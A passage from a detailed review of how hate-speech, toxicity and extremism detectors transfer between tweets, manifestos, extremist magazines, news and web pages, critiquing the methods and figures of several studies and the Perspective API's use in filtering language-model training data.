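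To measure topic bias, Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko automatically sorted the Wikipedia comments into twenty topics. Eleven concerned editing Wikipedia, such as page deletions and copyright tags. These topics made up 54% of all comments but only 18% of the toxic ones. A classifier trained on them alone mislabelled many ordinary tweets as toxic, apparently because it had learned to associate harmless text with discussion of Wikipedia. When the researchers removed only the harmless comments on these topics from the full training set, recall rose by 2 to 5 points in every category, and accuracy on harmless tweets rose from 96% to 97%.

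Topic bias was real and easy to reduce, but removing it closed little of the gap between 94% and 26%. The difference in definition more likely explains most of that gap, although the unusual keyword search used to collect the Waseem tweets may also contribute.

Swamy and colleagues used a classifier trained on OLID to relabel the other three datasets, which gives a sense of how far their labels diverge. The classifier labelled 57% of Waseem's sexist tweets as inoffensive. It also labelled as offensive 31% of the tweets that Davidson's annotators had marked as neither hateful nor offensive. Many of these contain swearing because the Davidson set began with a search for words in a hate-speech lexicon. Some of these disagreements must be classifier errors, but in others OLID's annotators would probably have disagreed with Waseem's or Davidson's.

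Written policies differ too. TikTok's policy, as quoted in *xList-Hate*, treats the claim that a protected group is physically or mentally inferior as hateful, while legal definitions often centre on incitement to violence or crime. Wikipedia's toxicity question doesn't require a target group. The polite pamphlet on ethnic inferiority described earlier would be hateful under TikTok's policy, perhaps lawful under the legal definitions, and possibly not toxic under Wikipedia's question. These differences matter more for formal prose than for insults, because an insult containing a slur meets nearly every definition.

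### Splitting the loss into "dataset" and "language"

Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *The Cross-Domain Generalization Cost of Offensive Language Detection*, wanted to quantify the causes of poor generalization. They fine-tuned a multilingual version of BERT on OLID, where it reached a macro-F1 of 0.795. They then tested it on MLMA, a collection of tweets in English, French and Arabic, without further training. It scored 0.431 on the English tweets, 0.366 on the French and 0.254 on the Arabic.

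The English tweets are in the same language as the training data, so Ren and colleagues call the drop of 0.364 the "dataset effect". They call the additional drops for French (0.065) and Arabic (0.177) the "language effect". By this measure, the dataset matters far more than the language. They attribute the dataset effect mainly to different annotation standards. OLID's annotators emphasised swearing and direct insults, while MLMA contains many indirect slurs on groups.

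They also asked how easily the loss could be reversed. The table gives macro-F1 on the MLMA tweets, except in the third row. The last row is calculated from the share of offensive tweets in each language.

| | English | French | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on OLID only | 0.431 | 0.366 | 0.254 |
| After 500 more examples in that language | 0.510 | 0.608 | 0.684 |
| Score on OLID after those 500 examples | 0.435 | 0.530 | 0.655 |
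| Trained on OLID and half of MLMA together (three methods) | 0.512–0.538 | 0.563–0.637 | 0.650–0.680 |
| Program that always answers "offensive" | 0.469 | 0.443 | 0.421 |

Five hundred examples helped a great deal in French and Arabic but damaged the classifier's performance on its original task. The damage varied widely, with three runs on different samples of English tweets leaving OLID scores of 0.371, 0.686 and 0.248. When Ren and colleagues kept OLID tweets in the training mix, OLID performance fell by only 3 to 4 points. A company that adds magazine articles to a detector for posts would be wise to keep posts in its training mix too.

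The inference about annotation standards is much less well supported than the measurements. Only 11.8% of the tweets in the English test set are inoffensive, yet that class determines half of the macro-F1 score. A program that labels every tweet offensive would score 0.469, higher than the trained classifier.

By a rough calculation, the change in class balance alone (a prior shift) could account for half of the "dataset effect". On the OLID test set, where about 28% of the tweets are offensive, the classifier caught 67.9% of the offensive tweets, and its macro-F1 implies that it wrongly flagged about 10% of the rest. If it kept exactly these two rates on the English MLMA tweets, its macro-F1 would still fall from 0.795 to about 0.61, because the offensive tweets it missed would far outnumber the few inoffensive ones. A fall in recall from 68% to about 41% would account for the other half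 of the effect, though other combinations of errors would too.

Ren and colleagues also measure the drop along a row, from one test set to another. None of their training methods got above 0.538 on the English MLMA tweets, even with half of that collection to learn from. Against this more realistic ceiling, the OLID classifier lost about 11 points, not 36. (They do stress class balance elsewhere in the paper, as the main influence on differences between the languages.)

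The difference that remains after these corrections still mixes several causes. Ren and colleagues counted an MLMA tweet as offensive unless its only label was "normal", so a tweet marked just "fearful" counted as offensive. MLMA's tweets also came from searches for words about identity, which changes both the topics and the kind of abuse. The "language effect" mixes causes too, since the French and Arabic sets contain different tweets with different class balances. The experiment shows convincingly that a change of dataset within one language can ruin a score, but it doesn't show that annotation standards are the reason.

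### Checklists and synthetic training data

*xList-Hate* is one of two projects from 2026 that tried to build detectors that transfer better. It replaces the single question "is this hate speech?" with ten narrower ones, and a large language model answers each separately with yes or no. The questions include whether the text targets a protected group, whether it dehumanises that group, and whether the writer endorses the hateful message or merely quotes it. A small decision tree then turns the ten answers into a verdict. Only the tree learns from the labelled dataset, so the detector has less opportunity to memorise the dataset's typical words.

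The researchers trained on three datasets in turn: Measuring Hate Speech and HateXplain, which both consist of social-media posts, and posts from the white-supremacist forum Stormfront. Each time they tested on the other two and on two additional test sets. They used ROC AUC to compare the checklist with ordinary fine-tuning of the same language models. The table gives some of the results, with a fine-tuned BERT for comparison.

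| Method | Training set | AUC in-domain | Mean AUC on the other four sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, fine-tuned | Measuring Hate Speech | 0.869 | 0.742 |
| Mistral 24B, fine-tuned | Measuring Hate Speech | 0.912 | 0.910 |
| Mistral 24B, checklist | Measuring Hate Speech | 0.842 | 0.897 |
| BERT, fine-tuned | HateXplain | 0.866 | 0.688 |
| Mistral 24B, fine-tuned | HateXplain | 0.924 | 0.658 |
| Mistral 24B, checklist | HateXplain | 0.830 | 0.901 |

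The paper emphasises relative AUC, the score on a new dataset as a percentage of the in-domain score, and the checklist usually does better on that measure. But its in-domain score is lower, which raises the percentage. In absolute terms, the checklist had the higher average on unfamiliar datasets in only 8 of the 24 comparisons, and in none of the eight with training on Measuring Hate Speech. Its advantage seems to be that it avoids very poor results. Mistral fine-tuned on HateXplain did little better than chance on one of the test sets, while the checklist version had no such failure on any of them.

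Some fine-tuned language models transferred well, which is perhaps the more important result. After training on Measuring Hate Speech, BERT lost 13 points of AUC in transfer, while Mistral lost almost none. The 2019 failures came from BERT and simpler systems, so they probably overstate how much a good modern detector would lose between sets of posts. AUC doesn't count errors that a new threshold would fix, so these losses are not comparable with the F1 drops above.

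In *PersonaHate*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) changed the training data instead. They had eight language models write monologues of two or three sentences in the voices of 2,285 invented characters, expressing positive or negative views of 34 identity groups. Six automatic judges labelled the results, and a text counted as hateful if at least four labelled it hateful. The researchers selected about 67,000 of 791,000 texts, with equal numbers of hateful and harmless examples for each group.

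DeBERTa-v3, an encoder much like BERT, was trained on these texts alone and reached an average F1 of 77.5 on four outside datasets. It scored 88.9 on HateBenchSet, which was also written by language models, but only 71.3 on HateXplain and 70.9 on Measuring Hate Speech. Most of that gap reflects how hard the datasets are rather than DeBERTa-v3's training on machine-written text, since GPT-4o-mini, which had no such training, scored 89.2 on HateBenchSet and 70.1 on Measuring Hate Speech.

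Zhang and colleagues tested detectors before and after the extra training, which gives better evidence of a match between training and test texts. Detoxify-BERT, an older toxicity detector, gained 11 points on HateBenchSet but lost 1 on Measuring Hate Speech.

The averages also somewhat overstate performance. Zhang and colleagues removed texts labelled offensive but not hateful from the test sets, which excluded many of the hardest cases, and they used HateXplain to choose the voting rule for their labels. Llama 3.1 70B, a much larger model, averaged 81.1 with only a prompt. The synthetic data therefore seems most useful for making small, fast detectors nearly as good as large ones. The experiment doesn't test formal prose, since every training text is a short monologue.

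### What a drop says about register

If a detector trained on tweets lost 20 points of macro-F1 on magazine articles, the drop would be in the middle of the range of losses that Swamy and colleagues found between sets of tweets. Nobody could tell how much of the drop came from formal prose unless the articles shared the tweets' definition of abuse and had a similar class balance and similar topics.

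In Wiegand and colleagues' matrix, a classifier trained on Wikipedia discussion comments scored 85.8 on the Founta tweets, 1.5 points below one trained on those tweets. A classifier trained on the Waseem tweets scored 60.9, 26 points below. Discussion pages and Twitter differ in audience and purpose, and tweets had a strict length limit, so moving from one to the other involves at least some change of register. The Waseem and Founta sets both come from Twitter and differ mainly in how their creators chose and labelled the tweets, so in this case sampling and definitions mattered far more than the kind of text.

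Razo and Kübler (2020), in *Investigating Sampling Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, report contrary evidence. They suspected that Wiegand and colleagues had confused the effect of sampling with that of the source, so they applied two sampling methods to the same collections. Among Wikipedia comments, F1 for the abusive class was 65.6 with broad sampling and 52.0 with sampling by topic. Among comments from Civil Comments, a commenting platform for news sites, the figures were 33.7 and 28.9. F1 therefore differed by 23 to 32 points between sources, but by only 5 to 14 between sampling methods. But these are in-domain scores, so they measure how hard each collection is to classify, not how much performance drops when a classifier is applied to a different collection. The two collections also used different labelling schemes, so "source" here covers more than register.

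A small loss in performance is easier to interpret than a large one because it shows that none of the differences between two datasets did much harm, unless their effects cancelled out. But the small loss from Wikipedia to Twitter is weak evidence that a classifier would work on magazines. In both datasets, about three-quarters of the abusive texts contain a word from a standard list of abusive terms. A classifier can use those words to detect abuse on either site, but not in an article without insults.

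## Experiments that move classifiers between posts and formal texts

Few researchers have trained a detector on posts and then run it on long, formal texts. The most direct test is *Automatic Detection of Online Jihadist Hate Speech* (2018), for which Tom De Smedt and two colleagues trained a classifier on jihadist tweets and applied it to manifestos, among other texts. They concluded that its performance was "relatively stable across domains", and their published counts allow readers to check this.

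### From jihadist tweets to manifestos

De Smedt and colleagues collected 49,311 tweets from 367 accounts they had identified by hand as jihadist. For the harmless class, they took 35,166 tweets by 66 users who wrote about subjects such as Islam, Iraq and Syria without spreading hate, including reporters, imams and an ISIS parody account. They added 15,000 random tweets on topics from cooking to sports, and trained on 45,000 tweets of each class.

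The classifier is a support vector machine, an older method that looks for the best boundary between two classes. Its features are character trigrams, or runs of three characters, so *kuffar* (unbelievers) becomes *kuf*, *uff*, *ffa* and *far*. Trigrams help with spelling variants such as *kufr*, which also contains *kuf*. A program can also count them in a text of any length, so it doesn't need to cut off a manifesto after 512 tokens.

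On held-out tweets, the classifier reached an F1 of 82%. The researchers also report 82% for both recall and precision, but these are averages over the two classes. According to their error counts, the classifier caught 84% of the hateful tweets and wrongly flagged 19% of the harmless ones.

They then took 50 jihadist manifestos from the text-sharing site JustPaste.it, each about 2,500 to 4,000 words long and written in Arabic, French or English. They mixed these with 450 random Wikipedia articles in the same languages. The classifier flagged 40 of the manifestos and cleared 390 of the articles, for an accuracy of 86%. The table compares this result with those from their other tests.

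| Test texts | Harmful texts flagged | Harmless texts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out tweets | 84% | 19% |
| Another collection of 17,000 tweets from pro-ISIS accounts | about 84% | about 0% |
| 5,000 messages from jihadist Telegram channels | 80% | not tested |
| 50 manifestos and 450 Wikipedia articles | 80% | 13% |
| *Alice in Wonderland* | – | 7% |

The classifier flagged 76% of the collection in the second row, but De Smedt and colleagues judged about a tenth of the tweets to be neutral reporting, and the classifier flagged none of those. They don't explain how they identified the neutral tweets. Only three of the collection's 100 or so authors also appear in the training data, so the result suggests that the classifier had learned more than the habits of particular accounts.

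The classifier's 86% accuracy on the manifesto test was below the 90% that a program would have scored by calling every text safe. Of the 100 texts the classifier flagged, 60 were Wikipedia articles, so its precision was 40%. If one text in a thousand were a manifesto, precision would fall to about 0.6%, or roughly 167 false alarms for every manifesto found.

Recall, however, was only slightly lower on the manifestos (80%) than on the tweets (84%), and the false-positive rate fell from 19% to 13%. If the test had contained equal numbers of manifestos and articles, as the tweet test did, F1 would have been about 83%, nearly the same as on tweets. With only 50 manifestos, the 95% confidence interval for recall runs from about 67% to 89%, so recall may have dropped substantially or even risen slightly. The result still gives some support to the claim of stability, and is evidence against the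 idea that a detector trained on posts must fail on formal prose.

The Wikipedia articles are the weak point because a random article, which might be about a village, a beetle or a footballer, differs from a manifesto in topic and vocabulary as well as ideology. One of the manifestos is *Impediments of Takfir*, by the al-Qaeda leader Asim Umar. A treatise on *takfir* (declaring other Muslims to be apostates) is bound to use words that were strong cues in the tweets. For example, 96% of the tweets that mentioned *shirk* (idolatry) were in the hateful class. A program that flagged every text on Islamic doctrine would flag most of the manifestos and almost none of the random articles, even if it could not recognise extremism.

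A better test would have included essays by mainstream scholars who argue against *takfir*, along with academic articles and news features about ISIS. If the classifier had flagged 80% of those too, its recall of 80% on manifestos would be worthless. It might do better than that, because the harmless training tweets included many about Islam and the war in Syria. But they came from just 66 accounts, and nobody has published the results of such a test.

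### Training with matched negatives

Researchers can also control for topic and register in the training data by using matched negatives, which are harmless texts chosen to share the register, topic and period of the harmful ones. If both classes contain forum posts and articles in similar proportions, register no longer predicts the label, so the classifier can't rely on it.

Yoder, Diab and colleagues (2023), in *A Weakly Supervised Classifier and Dataset of White Supremacist Language*, used this method on a large scale. They gathered white supremacist forum posts, tweets, chat messages and news articles, as well as books and manifestos split into paragraphs. They kept only texts on ideological topics, leaving 118,842 texts (10.7 million words). For the neutral negatives, they matched the forum posts with comments from two Reddit forums about politics and Europe, the articles with random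 US news, and the chats with ordinary chat messages. To find comparable tweets, they searched for words in the same proportions as in the white supremacist tweets, after removing derogatory terms. They also tried to take the same number of texts from each year.

A second set of negatives came from anti-racist forums, organisations and blogs. These texts mention many of the same ethnic groups as the white supremacist texts, but support those groups. This set was meant to stop the classifier from treating any mention of a minority as a sign of hate.

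The negatives do not fully match the white supremacist texts. Neither set of negatives includes books, but the white supremacist texts include paragraphs from works such as the novel *The Turner Diaries* and Anders Breivik's manifesto, so bookish prose always has the harmful label in training. The white supremacist texts are also longer, averaging 90 words against 54 for the neutral texts and 64 for the anti-racist ones. A classifier could also use source as a cue by learning to tell the forum 4chan from Reddit.

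The labels are also noisy, because they come from each text's source rather than from annotators who read it. To choose the topics, one researcher rated 20 posts from each on a scale from −1 (not white supremacist) to 1 (white supremacist). The six selected topics averaged between 0.15 and 0.55, so many of the "white supremacist" training texts probably express no such ideology.

Yoder and colleagues fine-tuned DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, and tested it on four sets of texts that people had labelled one by one. Three of the sets consist of social-media posts and are named after the researchers who first published them. For these, they used leave-one-out testing, training any classifier that used hand-labelled posts on two of the sets and testing it on the third. The fourth set contains 1,798 quotes from offline white supremacist propaganda, collected by the Anti-Defamation League,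 an American organisation that monitors antisemitism and extremism. The scores are ROC AUC values.

| Training data | Alatawi (tweets) | Rieger (forum posts) | Siegel (tweets) | Offline propaganda quotes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alatawi tweets only (BERT) | – | 0.819 | 0.839 | 0.891 |
| Hand-labelled posts from several sets | 0.552 | 0.820 | 0.847 | 0.685 |
| Large corpus with matched negatives | 0.710 | 0.878 | 0.873 | 0.851 |
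| Large corpus and hand-labelled posts | 0.700 | 0.898 | 0.889 | 0.892 |

On the three sets of posts, the large corpus gave clearly better results than the hand-labelled posts alone. This supports the method, but the corpus is also far bigger, and we can't tell from the table how much of the improvement came from matching and how much from size. The low scores on the Alatawi tweets mean little because the original annotators hardly agreed on how to label them.

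On the propaganda quotes, a BERT trained on about two thousand tweets scored 0.891, and the best classifier, whose training data included articles and books, scored 0.892. Formal training texts therefore brought no visible advantage over tweets, perhaps because the quotes are short. A slogan on a flyer can resemble a tweet more than an essay, so the experiment tests transfer from online to offline text but hardly to long formal prose. Yoder and colleagues report no test on whole articles, even though their training data includes some.

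Only 143 of the quotes express no white supremacist ideology, which leaves a margin of error of about two points either way. Because these 143 also come from the propaganda collection, the classifier could not score well just by recognising the source, but the test doesn't measure how often it would flag a newspaper article about white supremacists.

The classifiers in the first two rows both learned only from hand-labelled posts, yet their scores on the quotes differ by 21 points. Part of this gap may come from the different models or from chance. The definitions of white supremacism were also narrower in the Rieger and Siegel sets than in the Alatawi set. As in the transfers between sets of tweets, the choice and labelling of the training posts may matter a great deal.

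Yoder and colleagues tested the classifier on 762 harmless sentences that mention minority groups, taken from HateCheck, a set of short artificial test cases. When its negative training examples were all neutral texts, the classifier wrongly flagged 39.5% of these sentences. Replacing some of the neutral texts with anti-racist ones lowered this to 30.8%, but the mean AUC on the four other test sets also fell, from 0.843 to 0.828. The comparison slightly overstates the benefit, because all 762 sentences are harmless and a classifier that had simply become more reluctant to flag anything would also improve. Still, for a company worried about silencing critics of extremism, cutting false alarms by almost nine percentage points seems well worth a loss of 0.015 in AUC. For a detector of ISIS propaganda, the equivalent negatives would be texts by Muslim writers who argue against the group.

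### Propaganda in tweets, news and speeches

In *Cross-Domain Learning for Classifying Propaganda in Online Contents*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2020) tested how well propaganda classifiers transfer in several directions between tweets, news and political speeches. They describe propaganda loosely as misleading information spread to manipulate people. Propaganda differs from extremism, but this is one of the few experiments that include both posts and whole articles.

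They used several methods, but two are enough to show the pattern. The first, logistic regression, computes a weighted sum of features such as word counts. The second is a neural network that learns from pairs of texts, one more propagandistic than the other. They hoped that rankings would carry over better than yes-or-no labels. The test sets contain equal numbers of propagandistic and ordinary texts, so false-positive rates can be calculated from the published precision and recall.

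| Trained on | Tested on | Logistic regression: recall | Logistic regression: false-positive rate | Pairwise network: recall | Pairwise network: false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets | News articles | 19% | 10% | 67% | 37% |
| Tweets | Speeches | 6% | 2% | 33% | 59% |
| News articles | Tweets | 45% | 34% | 83% | 73% |
| News articles | Speeches | 89% | 85% | 97% | 92% |
| News sentences | News articles | 98% | 93% | 99% | 95% |

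Classifiers trained on tweets or news did poorly on other kinds of source. Logistic regression had an F1 of 0.93 when trained and tested on news articles from the same collection. When trained on tweets and tested on the same kind of article, it scored 0.30, and the pairwise network scored 0.66. Labelling every article as propaganda would score 0.67. No transfer from tweets or news to another kind of source scored above 0.68, although Wang and colleagues describe many of their cross-domain results as reasonably good.

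F1 understates the performance of the pairwise network in the first row, since it flagged 67% of the propagandistic articles and 37% of the ordinary ones. The network learned something from tweets that helped it classify articles, though far from well enough for practical use, and it did worse than chance on speeches.

Text length may be responsible for some of the failures. Logistic regression trained on news sentences flagged nearly every news article, whether propagandistic or not. When trained on whole speeches, it flagged only about 1% of the propagandistic tweets. This is probably because some of the features are raw word counts. In a long article, many small weights add up to an extreme score, high or low, while a tweet has too few words to move the score far from its starting point. A new threshold might fix some of these errors, but the researchers didn't report AUC, so it's unclear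 how many.

An even bigger problem is that the tweets' labels line up with their dates. All the propagandistic tweets date from 2016 and come from the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation that ran covert political accounts. All the ordinary tweets were randomly chosen from June 2009. A classifier can therefore separate the two groups by recognising politicians, events or hashtags that nobody was tweeting about in 2009. The classifier tested scored 0.82 on held-out tweets, but that may largely reflect its ability to date a tweet, which is little help in judging a news article.

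For the speeches, Wang and colleagues assumed that Joseph Goebbels was more propagandistic than Winston Churchill, and Donald Trump more than Barack Obama, so a classifier can learn to recognise the speakers instead of propaganda. The labels on the news articles depend on the outlet that published them. "Propaganda" therefore means something different in each source, and perhaps no single rule could fit all three, in which case λ in the Ben-David bound would be large. The bad results could reflect a strong effect of register, but they would also be unsurprising if register had no effect.

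To test for reliance on names, Wang and colleagues removed all proper nouns and retrained the classifiers. F1 on held-out tweets fell from 0.82 to 0.76 for logistic regression, which suggests that names had helped it to recognise topics. In the transfer from news articles to tweets, F1 fell from 0.51 to 0.43, and Wang and colleagues conclude that a detector needs to take account of whom a text is about. But in the transfer from tweets to news articles, F1 hardly changed (0.30 with names and 0.31 without). Names can help when the propaganda in both sources concerns the same people, but they aren't part of what makes a text propaganda, and they could also cause false alarms on honest reporting about those people.

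Adding tweets and speeches to the training data didn't help either. On news sentences, logistic regression reached an F1 of 0.62 when trained on news articles alone, but only 0.54 when trained on all three kinds of text. In Yoder and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, combining sources usually improved the scores, plausibly because their sources were all chosen to represent the same ideology, which would make the labels more consistent. A company adding formal texts to its training data should therefore check that the labels mean the same thing across sources before considering how much text to add.

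### From *Dabiq* to Twitter

Nouh, Nurse and Goldsmith (2019), in *Understanding the Radical Mind*, went in the opposite direction and used *Dabiq* to find ISIS supporters on Twitter. They derived features from *Dabiq*, calculated them for tweets, and trained a classifier on labelled tweets, rather than training one on the magazine and running it on tweets. So the experiment is about which properties of magazine prose are still useful in posts.

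The positive examples were tweets by pro-ISIS accounts, from the same public collection of 17,000 that De Smedt and colleagues had used. One experiment used tweets on trending topics such as sports and music as negatives. The other used tweets about ISIS by users who did not support it, which is a much better test of whether a detector can distinguish supporting ISIS from discussing it.

| Features | Accuracy against trending topics | Accuracy against other tweets about ISIS |
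|---|---|---|
| Typical words and phrases from *Dabiq* | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| Word vectors trained on *Dabiq* | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| All text features | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| User behaviour, such as mentions of others | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Psychological profile of the user | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The typical words and phrases were almost useless. In the first experiment, precision was 0.76 but F1 was only 0.37, about what a classifier would get on balanced classes if it gave nearly every tweet the same label. Nouh and colleagues found that single words helped somewhat but phrases of two or three words did not. They attribute this to differences in sentence structure between articles and tweets, which fits Biber's findings on register.

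Word vectors worked better. They represent each word as a list of numbers based on the words that tend to appear near it, so a tweet can resemble *Dabiq* without repeating its phrases. However, the classifier still learned from labelled tweets how to use the vectors. Vectors trained on ordinary newspapers might have worked equally well, and without that comparison it isn't clear how much training on *Dabiq* helped.

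The perfect scores are almost certainly an artefact. Nouh and colleagues calculated one psychological profile per user, by counting words in categories such as anger or "us" and "them", so all of a user's tweets share the same profile. They put 80% of the data in the training set and 20% in the test set, and they don't mention keeping each user's tweets together. With roughly 150 tweets per pro-ISIS account, a random split would put tweets from nearly every such account in both sets, and the classifier could recognise an account by the exact numbers in its profile.

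In the second experiment, the classifier could also reach a perfect score by detecting how much each person had written. The collection of harmless tweets has 122,000 tweets from 95,000 users, so most of those profiles are based on one or two tweets. A profile of 20 words has zeros in most categories, while a profile of 150 tweets does not. These results provide very little evidence about whether ISIS supporters share a psychology with the writers of *Dabiq*.

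### Magazines against other edited prose

A detector for harmful magazine articles has to separate them from harmless edited texts on the same subjects. Wignell, Chai and colleagues (2018), in *Natural Language Understanding and Multimodal Discourse Analysis for Interpreting Extremist Communications*, used reverse image search to collect such texts. They took 20 items from *Dabiq* and *Rumiyah*, each of a different type, and for each one found a web page that had reused one of its pictures. Most of these pages were news reports, commentary or blogs that described or opposed ISIS. The researchers ran all 40 texts through IBM Watson, a commercial language-analysis program.

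Watson assigned the category "Islam" to 19 of the 20 magazine texts and 16 of the 20 web pages. It also rated the sentiment of nearly all 40 as negative. A *Rumiyah* article on how to carry out an attack with a vehicle was one of the few exceptions, and got one of the most positive ratings. Watson scored fear higher in the web page than in the magazine text in 14 of the 20 pairs. A filter for angry or fearful texts about Islam would therefore flag many of the web pages and might miss the article on vehicle attacks.

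Vocabulary was more informative. The magazines hardly ever refer to the group as "ISIS", while the web pages usually do. Words such as "terrorist" and "propaganda" were frequent in the web pages and rare in the magazines. The web pages use Arabic almost only for names, while the magazines use many Arabic religious and military terms. Wignell and colleagues suggest giving the software a list of such terms, partly because it made mistakes like classifying *Dajjal*, the Islamic counterpart of the Antichrist, as a company.

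They concluded that no single feature or pair of features could separate promotion from reporting. The finding covers 40 hand-picked texts and one program from 2018, and they did not train or test a classifier. But comparing promotion with reporting is much harder and more relevant than comparing manifestos with random encyclopedia articles. The vocabulary differences also need testing on mainstream Islamic writing.

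De Pablo, Araque and Iglesias, in *Radical Text Detection based on Stylometry*, trained a classifier on edited prose. They compared "radical" texts with articles from CNN and *The New York Times* on related events. The classifier reached an F1 of 78.3% using six measures of style, including vocabulary richness and the share of adjectives, 89.6% using the 100 most common word pairs, and 92.3% using both.

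More than half of the radical class is ordinary journalism, so these figures do not measure the detection of extremism. The class contains 276 texts from *Dabiq* and *Rumiyah* and 349 articles from Al Jazeera, the Qatari news network, which the researchers included as an "alternative" source. The classifier may simply have learned to tell publishers apart, which is easier because the *New York Times* texts average 198 words and the *Dabiq* texts 970.

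On a formality scale based on parts of speech, the news articles scored 72.5, and all but one issue of the magazines scored slightly lower. This supports the expectation that the magazines are about as formal as newspapers. About 7% of the words in the magazines were uncommon in English, mostly terms like *khilafah* (caliphate), compared with under 2% in the news articles. A detector could use those words to separate the magazines from newspapers without learning anything about their arguments.

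Araque and Iglesias (2021), in *An Ensemble Method for Radicalization and Hate Speech Detection Online*, used a cleaner collection of 316 magazine texts and 152 news articles on ISIS-related topics. Their best classifiers reached a weighted F1 of about 0.95 on the magazines and 0.98 on one set of pro-ISIS and other Twitter accounts. In each case, the training and test data came from the same collection, so they did not test a classifier trained on posts on magazine articles, or the reverse.

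Even that transfer would have been unusual, because each example in the Twitter data combines everything collected from one account. These examples average more than 18,000 words, about twenty times the 950-word average of the magazine and news texts.

Their results also bear on whether emotion is a useful signal in any register. Their research group, GSI-UPM, says an earlier paper by the same two researchers showed that emotion can reliably indicate radicalisation. In the 2021 experiments, emotional features alone scored about 0.87 on that set of Twitter accounts but only 0.68 on the magazine collection, where ordinary word frequencies reached 0.89 to 0.94. News about terrorism also often uses angry and fearful language, as in Wignell and colleagues' pairs, so such language is a poor way to recognise magazine articles that promote terrorism.

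### Newer work

As of December 2026, no newer published experiment seems to train a detector on extremist posts and test it on magazine articles or manifestos. Among recent papers that come close, *Predicting the descent into extremism and terrorism* (Lane, Holmes and colleagues, 2025) classified 839 quotes by terrorists, extremists, campaigners and politicians from Wikiquote. The system correctly detected attitudes associated with extremism 81% of the time and with terrorism 97% of the time. The researchers used cross-validation within this one collection, so the experiment involves no change of register.

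In *Assessing Large Language Models for Online Extremism Research*, BERT struggled with several categories of extremist post because the training data contained too few examples. Zero-shot classification with a large language model avoids this problem. Nikolaev and Mattheis found that each of their models identified extremist content that matched its definition, but they did not test transfer from posts.

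The transfer experiments all use older methods, namely trigrams, word counts, and small neural networks such as DistilBERT. Mistral's scores were steady after training on Measuring Hate Speech, which suggests that a current model might transfer to magazines better than these did. Testing this would take little work, since the magazines are archived and researchers have already collected suitable news articles.

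## Observations of classifiers and language models on web pages

Developers train large language models on billions of web pages, and many try to remove the harmful ones first, often with detectors made for comments. These detectors have therefore scored a vast amount of longer and more formal writing, including news articles, books and encyclopedia entries. Usually nobody checked the scores by reading the texts, so most published figures describe how scores vary between kinds of text. Only a few small studies have measured errors.

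### The Perspective API on long documents

The best-known of these detectors is the Perspective API, a free service from Google's Jigsaw unit. Users send it a text and receive a score between 0 and 1 for toxicity, which Jigsaw defines as rude or unreasonable language likely to make people leave a discussion. The service started in 2017, and Jigsaw's *Supporting Online Conversations at Scale with AI* reports almost two billion uses a day. Jigsaw will close the service on December 31, 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

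*A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes how Jigsaw built the 2022 version of Perspective. Jigsaw first trained a model on unlabelled text, half of it from web pages and half from a collection of about 4.6 billion comments and messages. Each training passage had at most 512 bytes, or roughly 85 English words. Jigsaw then trained the model further on 38 million records labelled for toxicity. These came from texts that Perspective's users had sent in, which were probably mostly comments.

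Perspective scores are also easy to misread on web pages. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, note that Jigsaw scaled the scores on a collection in which half of the texts were toxic. Suppose a score of 0.9 meant a 90% chance of toxicity in that collection. In a web crawl where 2% of pages are toxic, a page with the same score would have only about a 16% chance of being toxic, because toxic texts are much rarer in the crawl (a prior shift).

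Of the 241 papers on Perspective that Hartmann and colleagues reviewed, 29 used it to filter training data for language models. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, examined such filtering on two then widely used collections. C4 consists of web pages from a 2019 crawl, and the Pile combines web text with books, research papers and other sources. Perspective's documentation recommended thresholds from 0.3 to 0.9. On C4, a threshold of 0.9 removed 5% of the data and one of 0.3 removed 39%.

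Longpre and colleagues measured toxicity only by Perspective's scores, and found that edited prose could score high. Books had the highest scores of any source in the Pile. High-scoring documents were about 2.5 times as long as the average document in C4 and 3.5 times as long in the Pile, and a separate classifier rated their writing as better than that of low-scoring documents. Longpre and colleagues point out that books are usually well edited but also contain strong language and erotic subjects. This explanation is plausible, but they had no human labels to check it against.

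Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues (2023), in *Adding Instructions during Pretraining*, split 15 datasets into samples of 2,000 tokens and found a similar pattern in Perspective's scores. Perspective gave a score of 0.5 or higher to 18% of the samples from BookCorpus2, a collection of books, but to less than 1% of those from Wikipedia and from collections of research papers. The low scores may well be correct, since research papers rarely contain insults, but we can't infer from them how Perspective would score a racist treatise in the style of a research paper.

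Prabhumoye and colleagues also scored ten documents of up to 10,000 characters in three ways: whole, in 2,000-character chunks and in 5,000-character chunks. They averaged the scores for the chunked versions. The table shows three of the ten documents.

| Length in characters | Whole document | 2,000-character chunks | 5,000-character chunks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,971 | 0.240 | 0.261 | 0.240 |
| 6,964 | 0.221 | 0.364 | 0.355 |
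| 9,917 | 0.085 | 0.205 | 0.243 |

The ranking of the documents also changed. The longest of the ten documents in the table had the fifth-lowest score when Perspective scored it whole, but the third-highest when it was scored in chunks of 5,000 characters.

Perspective may have ignored most of each text. Hartmann and colleagues cite a 2023 finding that it scored only the first 501 characters of any input, a limit that Perspective's documentation doesn't mention. If the limit already applied in these tests, the score for the whole 9,917-character document depended on only its first 5%. Splitting the document into two chunks would raise that share to 10%, and five chunks would raise it to 25%. The scores of all ten documents fit this explanation but don't prove it. Under such a limit, a developer who filtered whole documents would have kept or deleted a six-page article based on its first paragraph.

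### Web pages with expert labels

Filtering studies like these need a set of pages labelled by people to measure errors. Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) created one in *Towards Safer Pretraining*. They used GPT-4 Omni, an OpenAI model, with a deliberately broad prompt to find about 50,000 pages that might touch on a harmful subject among a million random pages. From these they chose pages on a range of topics, then added some unrelated ones, for a total of 491. Two specialists labelled every page independently and then discussed their disagreements. They agreed fairly well, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.77, where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

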